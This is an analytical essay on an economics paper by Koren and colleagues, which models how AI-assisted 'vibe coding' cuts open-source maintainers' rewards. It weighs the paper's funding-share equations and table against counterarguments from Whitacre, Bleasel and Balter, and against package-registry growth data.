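Many maintainers earn nothing from their readers, so they lose no income when those readers leave. In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) accepts that Tailwind's case proved the economists were right about businesses that sell to people who read the documentation. But he argues that open source is a way for communities to develop software, not a business model, and that the failure of one way of funding it doesn't mean open source is dead. Whitacre helps run two schemes that raise money for open source, so he has an interest in this view, but he is right that funding varies widely.

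Learner describes maintainers with quite different arrangements. Stenberg works full-time on curl, but all its other contributors have been volunteers. Rich Harris, creator of the web framework Svelte, has maintained it as a Vercel employee since 2021. If half of Svelte's users stopped reading its documentation, his salary would not automatically fall by half.

Koren and colleagues have two replies. The first is that unpaid maintainers are rewarded in other ways. The paper interprets reward broadly, to include being discovered and finding work. PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper* reports Koren's view that community recognition, reputation and job prospects could all suffer. He also asked Learner, from the perspective of a developer who wants to be popular among humans, "why should I write something that is only used by machines?"

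This answers the claim that unpaid work has no reward to lose, but it doesn't apply to every volunteer. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, separates people who publish code to build a company or product, people who want to look like contributors, and people who want to help other developers and expect nothing back. Bleasel was discussing a different threat, that an agent could copy a project within a week, and thought it mainly concerned the first group. The loss of engagement threatens the second group too, because they want attention. It threatens the third much less, although some would surely miss hearing from the people they help.

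A maintainer's reputation may also survive the switch to AI better than Assumption 3 implies, because agents' installations still add to a package's download count. Under Assumption 3, the maintainer gains nothing from those installations.

The second reply is a version of the model in which only part of the reward depends on how people use the package:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} = 1 - (1 - \alpha)\rho v$$

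α is the share of reward that stays the same however people use the package, such as a grant or an employer's salary. ρ is the fraction of the remaining reward that a maintainer loses when a user switches to AI. Assumption 3 is the special case in which α is 0 and ρ is 1.

If 70 percent of users use AI and still contribute nothing to the revenue that depends on use, maintainers' reward falls by 0.7 × (1 − α), where α is the share of revenue that doesn't depend on how people use the software. To keep this fall within the 11 percent limit, α must be at least 0.84. Koren and colleagues say that funding from companies and foundations is well below this level in many parts of open source.

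The 84 percent is what it would take to prevent any fall in new projects. It is not the point at which open source collapses, or even the point at which users become worse off. The same equations give these results for other values of α:

| Share of reward independent of use (α) | Reward left | New projects, before AI = 100 | Benefit to users, before AI = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 26 | 64 |
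| 35% | 55% | 54 | 100 |
| 50% | 65% | 68 | 114 |
| 84% | 89% | 100 | 144 |

If half of the reward is independent of use, developers start about a third fewer projects, but users are still better off than before AI because the remaining packages are much easier to use. Users break even when about 35 percent of the reward is independent of use, so 84 percent is not the minimum open source needs to survive. Koren and colleagues would still want more projects, since in their model the market produces too few packages even without AI. The 35 percent figure is less certain than the 84 percent, because it depends more on θ and σ.

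Much of the disagreement between Whitacre and the economists is therefore about the size of α, which neither side has measured. The paper's figures on enterprise buyers and on organisations' contributions don't show what share of maintainers' reward is independent of use. A survey could ask maintainers how much of their income comes from salaries, grants, sponsors and customers who found them through the documentation, but reputation would be harder to value.

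A change in ρ could also prevent the forecast decline. If all revenue depended on use, AI users would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much as direct users to keep the number of new projects from falling. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often their tools use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. Whitacre had earlier proposed that cloud providers add a charge for open source to their bills. He discussed it with a couple of companies and concluded that the necessary coordination is very difficult.

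### What the model leaves out

Koren and colleagues list several limitations of their model. It leaves out teams, though they think including them would soften the effect only slightly. It also leaves out business software sold by subscription, where the seller can charge for access directly, and most network effects, which could speed up a decline.

Perhaps the most important limitation is that packages in the model differ only in quality, while real ones also differ in visibility. A package that thousands of other packages depend on may have had few human readers before AI, so its maintainer has little attention to lose. The maintainer of a package that developers choose by name, such as Tailwind, has much more to lose. Koren and colleagues accept that some packages could gain from vibe coding even if users lose overall.

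Koren's predictions about who is at risk also go beyond what the model derives or tests. According to PC Gamer, he told The Register that large projects would not disappear overnight, but that promising new ones would struggle to get started and maintainers of marginally successful ones might give up. The model compares the situation before AI with the one after everyone has adjusted. It doesn't follow maintainers over time or assume that new projects have particular difficulty finding users. His predictions are still reasonable guesses about how a decline would happen.

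Whitacre's main counterexample is OpenClaw, an AI assistant that Peter Steinberger built largely by vibe coding. Within three months it had become the 14th most popular project on GitHub by stars, and Steinberger was placing it in a foundation instead of turning it into a business. OpenClaw shows that vibe coding can produce a popular open-source project, but people choose it by name and hold meetups about it, so it has plenty of the human attention that the January paper predicts less visible packages will lose.

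More seriously, the model holds the cost of sharing and maintaining a package, τ, fixed when AI arrives, although AI may reduce it. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward divided by this cost (π/τ), so a lower cost offsets a lower reward. If the reward falls by 70 percent and the cost halves, the number of packages falls to 60 percent of its old level instead of 30 percent.

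*AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes such a saving. Balter maintains a 15-year-old WordPress plugin and made only seven changes to it in 2023, because catching up on the work had become more trouble than ignoring it. AI agents now do most of the chores, while Balter checks every change and makes the decisions. This is one experienced developer's account, however, and other maintainers have had more work reviewing poor AI-written submissions. Overall, τ could therefore rise or fall.

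When developers use AI but users still deal with projects directly, the model predicts more projects but no increase in published packages, because the extra projects are not good enough to be worth sharing. *The Customer Is the Builder* found that the growth of new packages sped up on all four registries it examined after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On PyPI, this held even when counting only projects with a second release within 90 days. This is hard to explain with the model unless sharing became easier or more rewarding, although spam and changes in registry rules may account for some of the acceleration.

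The preceding two years fit the January forecast better. Between ChatGPT's release and the arrival of agents, as public questions were disappearing from Stack Overflow, average annual growth in new packages slowed from 26 to 1 percent on PyPI and from 39 to 19 percent on crates.io. The timing doesn't show that lost engagement caused the slowdown, and growth recovered on both registries just as agents were giving developers less reason to deal with projects themselves. The number of new packages is also a poor measure of whether anyone still maintains the old ones, and a count of active maintainers would be a better one.
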